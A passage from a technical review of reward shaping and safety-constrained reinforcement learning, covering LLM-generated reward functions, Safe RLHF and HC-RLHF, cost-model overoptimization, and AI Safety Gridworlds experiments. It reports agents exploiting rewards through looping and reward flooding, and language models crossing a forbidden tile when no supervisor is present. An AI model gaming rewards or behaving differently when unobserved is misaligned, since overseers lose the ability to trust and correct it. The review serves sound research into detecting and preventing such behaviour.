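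*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still give a positive shaping reward. With a potential of −1 and γ at 0.99, an agent that stands still receives 0.01 at every step. If it stands there forever, the discounted total is 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1. An agent that walks to the goal from the same place also receives shaping rewards with a discounted total of 1, plus the reward for arriving.

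Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or rewards. Another kind of bonus may still preserve it in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it does.

The rule leaves the choice of potential open, but the ideal one is the highest return the agent can expect from each state. With that potential, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state, so the agent can identify the best action from the next step's shaped reward alone. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial value estimate. A poor potential can therefore slow learning, even though it leaves the best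 policy unchanged.

### What the guarantee leaves open

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained PPO agents on two 9×9 grids, one divided by a wall and the other by a strip of lava, each with a single opening. The agents could see only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around them. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third, "naive" bonus rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalize moving away. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds throughout training. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

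| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned the task. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and yields a reward of about 0.118 each time. Repeating this indefinitely has a discounted value of 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is comparable to the return from reaching the goal.

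The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grid, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and it made agents step into lava more often early in training. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential has to jump to zero. Halfway along the route, this jump gives a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The discounted bonuses over a whole episode are the same whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. With the 7×7 view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

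On the wall grid with the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned and moved in loops until time ran out. The researchers suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, but two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

### Asking a language model to write the bonus

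The shortest-path potential required a map, and most tasks don't come with one. A language model may know enough about keys and doors to suggest useful bonuses from a written description. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this in 13 environments. (This is the third team in this report with a first author named Wang.) Nine were MiniGrid tasks and four were simulated robots. All agents trained with PPO under one of five conditions:

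- only the environment's own reward;
- a reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt;
- a function that the model revised up to three times after short trial runs;
- a function written by a person;
- a novelty bonus, which pays the agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly.

The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from Anthropic), wrote a Python function that computes the shaped reward at every step. The function can store earlier events, for example to give the bonus for the key only once. For the revised version, the researchers trained an agent on the function for 500 episodes on the grid tasks, or 200 on the robot tasks. They then gave the model its code, the results and an automatic diagnosis. The diagnosis included a warning of reward hacking if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 while the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time.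 If the average was below 0.1 and the agent succeeded less than 10% of the time, it included a warning that the bonuses might be too weak.

The table shows the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, in percent. The bottom two rows give the average return instead, because those tasks have no success criterion.

| Environment | Own reward only | One attempt | Revised | Written by a person | Novelty bonus |
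|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
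| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reacher (arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| FetchReach (arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

Shaping made the biggest difference on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, which break down into clear stages. On LavaGap and FourRooms, every shaped reward did worse than the environment's own. Three of the hardest grid tasks stayed below 8% in every condition. The novelty bonus looks worse than it should because the researchers used one untuned strength throughout. At a tenth of that strength, it solved DoorKey-5×5 completely but still reached only 0.9% on DoorKey-8×8.

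The 58.3% success rate for a single attempt on DoorKey-8×8 has a standard deviation of 47 points, so most runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To find out why, the researchers trained five agents on each of five generated reward functions. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance (interval 66 to 100%), and differences between training seeds for almost none.

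### What went wrong in the generated rewards

The most damaging fault was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key, so holding it for 100 steps gave as much reward as the environment's maximum for reaching the goal. In the trial run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. After three revisions, the function no longer rewarded holding the key, and the success rate in full training was 99%.

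The second common fault was misreading the interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Incomplete instructions nearly always caused this, since it disappeared once the prompt described the interface in full. A third fault, bonuses too small to matter, was rarer.

The generated functions did not have to follow the potential-based rule, so none was guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But unlike training on a learned reward model, these tasks have a direct measure of success in the environment. A high shaped reward with a low success rate is therefore a sign of flooding, and no gold model is needed to detect it.

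The diagnosis was sometimes wrong. In a test with only three seeds, removing the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the warning had led the model to discard useful bonuses. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the recorded success rate was always zero and the rewards were large, so the original diagnosis reported reward hacking every time. The researchers replaced it for those two tasks (the table shows the new version), but the revised rewards still gave no reliable gain. On Hopper, training on the ordinary reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 nearly doubled the return, to 882.

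### Why the comparison needed matched prompts

Part of the increase from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 could have come from better advice in the prompt rather than from feedback. The revision prompt included a general list of common mistakes, such as rewarding every step, and the one-attempt prompt didn't.

Longer training did not explain the improvement, since agents trained without shaping for as many episodes as the revised version used in total reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. The advice given to the language model mattered more. When the model received only the numerical results of the trial run, its revised functions reached 68.6% and 11.5%. Adding the general list of mistakes raised this to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the specific diagnosis raised it to 97.6% and 86.7%, though these last gains could be due to chance.

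Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which the two conditions differed only in whether the model revised the generated function. Both conditions received the same full interface description and the same list of mistakes, and each pair of runs started from the same function and the same seed. They repeated the test with two stronger language models.

| Language model | Task | One attempt (%) | Revised (%) | Difference (95% interval) |
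|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

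None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest evidence for revision comes from Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision helped in four pairs and made no difference in six. The p-value is how often randomly assigning signs to the differences would give a result at least this extreme. With only four nonzero differences, it is 2 in 16, or 0.125, however large they are, and correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75. The experiment was therefore too small to detect this kind of improvement, so its result doesn't show that revision is useless.

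Haiku's revised functions reached 86.7% on KeyCorridor in the first experiment but only 46.5% here, with fuller instructions. Such a large swing makes any single average on that task hard to trust. A method that generated several functions and chose among them also worked about as well as diagnostic revision, with the same number of model calls and training episodes. It tried two functions and picked the better one, then tried two revisions, written from the results without the diagnosis, and kept the best function. It reached 98.4% and 61.7% on the two tasks, and these differences from diagnostic revision could also be due to chance. Trying several functions is still an obvious approach when most of the variation comes from which function the model happens to write.

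### Plans and scores as bonuses

A language model can also supply the potential. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked language models for a plan and set a state's potential to the number of planned subgoals the agent had completed. Plans made of individual movements consistently failed to reach the goal until the researchers added a program that rejected impossible actions and asked the model again. The resulting bonuses helped three algorithms learn from fewer attempts.

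The formula Φ(s′) − Φ(s) omits the discount factor, so the bonuses don't cancel exactly when γ is below 1. If an agent could complete a subgoal and undo it one step later, with γ = 0.99 it would gain 1 and then lose 0.99 in discounted terms. This loophole is much smaller than the one in the naive bonus, but the original proof doesn't cover this formula.

Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, instead had a language model score every new state from 0 to 10 for how much it helped the agent towards its goal. They combined this score with a novelty bonus on DoorKey-8×8 and reported that the combination clearly beat novelty alone. But they ran each version only three times. The best run used novelty alone, and one run of each version learned nothing, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

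### Checkable answers in language-model training

Mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers give language models a sparse reward of the same kind. DeepSeek relied on such rewards for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. For R1-Zero, the version trained without prior examples of reasoning, it used only rules that checked the answer and its format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models there because policies may hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. The final R1 used reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

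A checker is still a proxy. A response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and guessing on a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. A program can pass its tests by returning stored outputs for the test inputs. The checker can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A reward for completing a task also doesn't account for harm done along the way.

A checker's mistakes matter more when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 1% of rewards go to wrong answers. If it is right 1% of the time, about half do. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern with language-model judges, which policies exploited only on hard problems.

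### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the correctness of the answers explains why a model improves after training on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics from Alibaba, on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were as follows.

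| Reward given for | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random choice | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO. Without clipping, the gain disappeared. Random advantages are unrelated to the responses, so their updates should cancel out on average, but clipping biases them. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach, but the lower limit of 0.68 can stop a decrease. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model often worked through problems in Python-like code, which was associated with higher accuracy, and the share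 of responses that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%. The spurious rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on problems published after its release. The researchers also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on those.

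The two explanations are compatible. Contamination would explain why the model could already produce the answers, and clipping would explain why training on an uninformative reward makes it produce them more often. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) separately argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated how well the models did before training, so some of the reported gains may have come from learning the expected answer format.

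A comparison with the untrained model includes all of these effects, much as the first comparison of generated reward functions included the effect of better instructions. A run with random rewards is a better baseline because it uses the same training but its rewards contain no information about correctness. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers improved the score by 29.1 points over the untrained model, but only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, or about a quarter of the total gain.

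## Training with a separate safety cost

A reward for success doesn't penalize harm done along the way, so a designer can attach a separate cost to harmful behaviour. The cost may come from the environment, for example as a one-bit warning of danger, or from a model trained on human judgments of harm. The designer must also decide how the cost should affect training.

### A weight or a limit

One option is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight w, so that training maximizes

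J_R(π) − w × J_C(π),

where J_R is a policy's expected reward and J_C its expected cost. The other option is to set a limit d:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose each violation of a safety rule has a cost of 1, so that expected cost is the violation rate. Policy A has an average reward of 10 and violates the rule in 5% of episodes, while policy B has an average reward of 8 and violates it in 1%. With a fixed penalty weight w, A scores 10 − 0.05w and B scores 8 − 0.01w, so A scores higher when w is below 50 and B when it is above 50. A 2% limit on the violation rate rules out using A all the time, but the agent can pick a policy at random before each episode. If it picks A with probability q, its violation rate is 1% + 4% × q. To stay within the limit, q can be at most 25%, which gives an average reward of 8.5.

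No fixed weight makes that mixture the only best choice. At a weight of 50, A, B and every mixture of them all score 7.5. A designer who wanted a violation rate of at most 2% would get 5% with a weight of 49 and 1% with a weight of 51.

The penalty is the better choice if the designer knows how much harm a violation does relative to reward. If each violation does as much harm as 30 points of reward do good, then after subtracting that harm, A is worth 8.5 and the mixture 7.9. More often, a designer can name an acceptable violation rate but can't express the harm in units of reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences. One of their reasons is accountability, since raising a limit from 2% to 5% openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.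 However, when reward and safety conflict, the best policy under a limit commits as many violations as the limit allows, as the mixture does.

### The Lagrangian method

To train under a limit, researchers usually turn it into a penalty whose weight changes during training. They look for

the maximum over π of the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

The weight λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes the objective as low as one likes, so such a policy can't be the maximum. If a policy is within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0 or the bracket is zero, and only the reward remains. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating the multiplier:

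λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

With η = 100 in the example and λ starting at 0, a policy that always switched immediately to the better option would begin with A, and each step would raise λ by 100 × 0.03, or 3. After 17 steps λ would be above 50 and the policy would switch to B, which lowers λ by 1 per step. From then on the policy would spend about three steps on B for each step on A, averaging a 2% violation rate and a reward of 8.5, which is the right answer. But the final policy is either A or B, and it breaks the limit if training stops on A. Real policies change more gradually, but they can oscillate too. One remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total.

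Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values used as its step size. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight, but each attempt takes a full training run.

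### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models trained on human preferences. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A full answer to a request for help with a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so an annotator who can give only one overall preference has to decide privately how to weigh the two. In this study, annotators ranked responses separately for each quality. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference.

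An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings to give the more harmful response a higher score. It also learned from the safety labels to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Comparisons alone leave the zero point arbitrary, so without the labels a limit on the cost score would have no fixed meaning.

The team first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they relaxed it to a limit on the average. This concedes more than it did in the example, where the average cost was the violation rate. If half of a model's responses have a cost of +5 and half have −5, the average is zero even though half are harmful. The team used a limit of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They updated the multiplier's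 logarithm, which keeps it positive:

log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected new comparisons, retrained the reward and cost models, and trained the policy again, adding adversarial prompts from the second round on. Annotators labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

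Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the safety cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than Safe RLHF did. These results favour an adaptive weight, but a multiplier that settles acts as a fixed weight from then on, so a finer search near its final value might have narrowed the gap.

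### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier using noisy estimates of the average cost, so the final policy may still exceed the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that a policy must pass before the algorithm returns it. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts with a limit τ and an acceptable failure probability δ, which was 10% in the experiments. It sets aside some prompts for the test and trains the policy on the rest with the Lagrangian method, under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

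mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the test set. With 128 responses per batch and 4,000 in the test set, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, the mean cost then has to stay about 2 points below the limit. The margin is there because training repeatedly checks the cost on the same data, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

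The trained policy then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. A one-sided t-test gives an upper bound on the expected cost:

mean held-out cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers).

With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 4 and a t of 1.28, the bound is only 0.08 above the mean. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can fall back on the original model.

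The algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy with an expected cost above τ is at most δ. Such a policy can pass only if the upper bound falls below its true expected cost, and the t-test limits the chance of that to δ. "No solution found" counts as safe by definition. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation with thousands of answers, and that prompts in use resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users who rephrase requests to evade detection would break the second assumption. The guarantee also covers only one use of the test set, so a developer who kept training new policies until one passed would run a higher risk.

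They trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini then compared responses to 100 new prompts from the two larger models. (The smallest followed a similar trend, but the paper gives no figures for it.)

| Model | Quality | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
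| Qwen2.5-3B | helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The leads in helpfulness are too large to attribute to chance. The leads in harmlessness, which the method was meant to improve, are less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, gaps at least this large would occur about 6% and 10% of the time.

HC-RLHF's responses were more helpful than Safe RLHF's despite its stricter safety constraint. The learned reward model also scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 92% of the cases where both Qwen2.5-3B responses were safe. Tightening a constraint can't raise the highest reward available, so the gain probably comes from better optimization. HC-RLHF used RLOO, while the original Safe RLHF used PPO. If the Safe RLHF runs in this comparison also used PPO, the difference in algorithm could explain the gain.

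To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with a limit of 0. None of the policies exceeded the limit, which is consistent with a failure rate below 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these runs don't show how well the test rejects unsafe policies. In a single trial on Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF met all but −9 and −12.

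### Overoptimizing the learned cost

The main objection to both methods is that the learned cost is also a proxy. The policy trains on reward − λ × cost, so it gains from any harm the cost model misses. In the earlier example, suppose the cost model misses half of policy A's violations and none of B's. A's measured rate is then 2.5%, and a mixture with two thirds A meets the 2% limit exactly. The reward rises from 8.5 to 9.3, but the true violation rate is 3.7%, nearly twice the limit.

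HC-RLHF's safety test would pass this mixture no matter how many prompts it used, because the same cost model scores the answers. Testing on held-out prompts protects against overfitting but not against overoptimization.

The cost models make mistakes. Those in *Safe RLHF* classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the second and third, after the adversarial prompts were added. Chittepu and colleagues trained HC-RLHF's cost model on comparisons alone, without safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary. An average cost below zero is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the guarantee holds exactly.

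*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the related problem that comparing two harmless responses forces the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. It proposes training the cost model as a classifier instead. But Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found it much less effective at reducing harm.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 responses from a policy for each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those that the safety classifier Llama Guard rejected, and kept the remaining response with the highest reward. A second classifier then judged whether that response was safe. With a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of selected responses judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With a newer reward model from Skywork,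 this share fell to 6.8%.

The responses and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how each reward model ranked the unsafe responses that passed the filter. The Safe RLHF reward model was trained on helpfulness separately from harm, which gives it little tendency to score harmful answers lower. This may be why it made the filter's errors worse. If so, separating the two signals has a drawback, since the cost model must detect every harmful response by itself.

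Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits this effect but can't remove it. If a share κ of the accepted responses is unsafe, Wachi and colleagues prove that a policy at a χ² divergence of D from those responses has an unsafe share of at most

κ + √(D × κ × (1 − κ)).

When κ is 1% and D is 1, the bound is 11%, and the original 1% remains even when D is 0. The experiment selected among a fixed model's responses and used a classifier as the gold standard, so its percentages may not carry over to training. A policy in training could also learn new kinds of response that the cost model misjudges.

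Raising the multiplier doesn't help if the cost model has missed a harm completely. In an example from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), an unsafe action gets a reward of 1 and a safe one gets 0, and the cost model predicts zero cost for both. Even if the multiplier is updated using the real cost, it grows forever while the policy stays unsafe, because the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, which is zero. HC-RLHF updates the multiplier using the learned cost, so the multiplier wouldn't grow and the developer would have no warning.

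A limit on average cost can also miss rare, severe harms, even when the cost model scores them correctly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting policy's. Its constraint adds up the improvements at each level of the distribution and requires a minimum total. But it doesn't count levels where costs rose, so a policy could meet it by making mild responses milder while its worst 1% became more harmful. Putting more weight on the highest costs reduces this risk.

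HC-RLHF's test does address a narrower concern, that a low average cost on the held-out prompts was due to chance. It could also account for the cost model's errors if people labelled the held-out answers. A test of the same size would need 4,000 labels for each candidate policy, and the labels would still have to include every harm that matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes hazards whose cost the model underestimates from hazards that the designer never specified, and human labels in 14 categories would correct only the first kind of error.

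## Experiments that compare task reward with added safety feedback

A learned cost is a proxy, so a policy that satisfies it may still do unmeasured harm. In a small artificial world, the designer can define both the reward the agent receives and a preferred measure of performance that the agent never sees. Jan Leike and colleagues published a set of such worlds, the AI Safety Gridworlds, in 2017, in which researchers judge the agent by this hidden score. In some of the worlds the reward and the hidden score differ, so researchers can measure what a safety signal adds to the task reward.

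### One grid with two scores

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of the Absent Supervisor grid in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes three steps and crosses a punishment tile, while the detour takes nine steps. Crossing the tile always lowers hidden performance by 30, but it lowers the visible reward by 30 only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there.

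| Behaviour | Visible, supervised | Visible, unsupervised | Average visible reward | Average hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always crosses the tile | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

An agent that maximizes visible reward crosses only when the supervisor is away. An agent that always crosses has a worse hidden score, but it also gets less visible reward than the safe agent, so the pursuit of reward can't explain its behaviour.

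### Language models without training

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and ran four language models on them for 100 episodes per grid, with at most 50 steps per episode. The table gives the average visible reward, then the average hidden performance, for four of the grids. In Sokoban, the agent can push a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. In Tomato Watering, it can make dry tomatoes look watered.

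| Model | Absent Supervisor | Sokoban | Tomato Watering | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 37.4 / 28.5 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 32.3 / 22.8 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

On Absent Supervisor, the visible reward is 13.5 to 17.1 points higher than hidden performance. Because the penalty is 30, this gap means the models crossed the tile unsupervised in 45 to 57 of the 100 episodes, nearly every time the supervisor was away.

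Çağatan and Zhao describe this as specification gaming that appears without any training, which seems too strong. Their prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but neither a goal nor the reward, so the models were given no reward to game. The models also crossed in front of the supervisor, and their visible rewards were well below the roughly 40 that the detour would have earned. They probably took the shortest path to what looked like a goal.

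A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a grid that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it had misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect.

Boat Race needs separate treatment because its visible reward and hidden score use different scales. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which contain arrows. Each step costs 1 point of visible reward, and entering an arrow cell clockwise earns 3. The hidden score rises by 1 for each clockwise step and falls by 1 for each counterclockwise step. Over 50 steps, running clockwise laps and repeatedly stepping clockwise onto one arrow and back both give a visible reward of 25, but the laps give a hidden score of 50 and the back-and-forth steps give 0. All four models had a higher hidden score than visible reward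 on this grid, so the difference between the two does not measure hacking.

To check whether the models had merely misunderstood the task, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps of the Boat Race track. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that an unclear task isn't the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.4 without any stated goal. But the added instruction closed 54% of the gap between the two models' scores, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability, since only Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasons at length before acting. They ran this test only on Boat Race. The equivalent test on Absent Supervisor would be to tell the model that the tile is forbidden.

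### Training on the visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO on the visible reward. Before training, all four performed close to the worst possible level. The table gives approximate results for the two larger models after training, again with the visible reward first.

| Grid | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
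| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 / −56 | 25 / 10 (two of three runs) |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 / −63 | 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −24 / −23 | 22 / 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35 / −29 | 22 / 0 |

The paper's introduction says that training fails to improve hidden performance and can degrade it. In these four rows, however, hidden performance rose by 23 to 88 points as the models learned to reach the goal, although they learned to do so unsafely. The gap between the two scores widened, as the paper also says, but this is not overoptimization as defined here, because the hidden score didn't peak and then fall.

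Çağatan and Zhao attribute the remaining gap to a failure of exploration, in which the model settles on an early success before it finds the safe policy. This explanation fits the 7B model on Absent Supervisor, because the model would have earned more visible reward by taking the detour. It fits the 14B model less well. That model earned a visible reward of 40, which is more than an agent can earn by always crossing, so it must often have taken the detour when supervised and crossed when unsupervised. This behavior is close to the best policy for the visible reward, so further exploration would not lead the model away from it.

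On Boat Race, stepping back and forth earns as much visible reward as completing laps, so training on that reward would not favor laps even if the agent had explored both behaviors.

This also explains why four attempted remedies did little. All four can help a policy find more visible reward, but none adds information about the hidden score. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares actions taken from the same state to give more precise credit to single steps, but it made no difference. Neither did showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe policy on Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for random variation in the model's output changed nothing, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

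Island Navigation, one of the other grids, does show a pure failure of exploration. Its visible reward and hidden performance are the same, and falling into water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because ending early loses fewer points than wandering until time runs out. One 14B run escaped this and reached the goal. Without a control like this, a researcher could easily blame the reward for a difficulty in learning.

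### Adding one-bit warnings

Gallego supplied the missing information about safety in a very simple form. His method, EPO-Safe, doesn't change the model's weights. The model's prompt contains a short set of rules, which at the start says only to navigate to the target efficiently. In each round the model plans three episodes, reads a record of what happened, and rewrites the rules. The rules are all that carries over to the next round. He compared four conditions:

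- warnings: the record includes the visible reward and marks each step that was dangerous;
- reward only: the model rewrites its rules from the visible reward, without the warnings;
- fixed prompt: the rules never change;
- chain of thought: the rules never change, but they tell the model to reason step by step.

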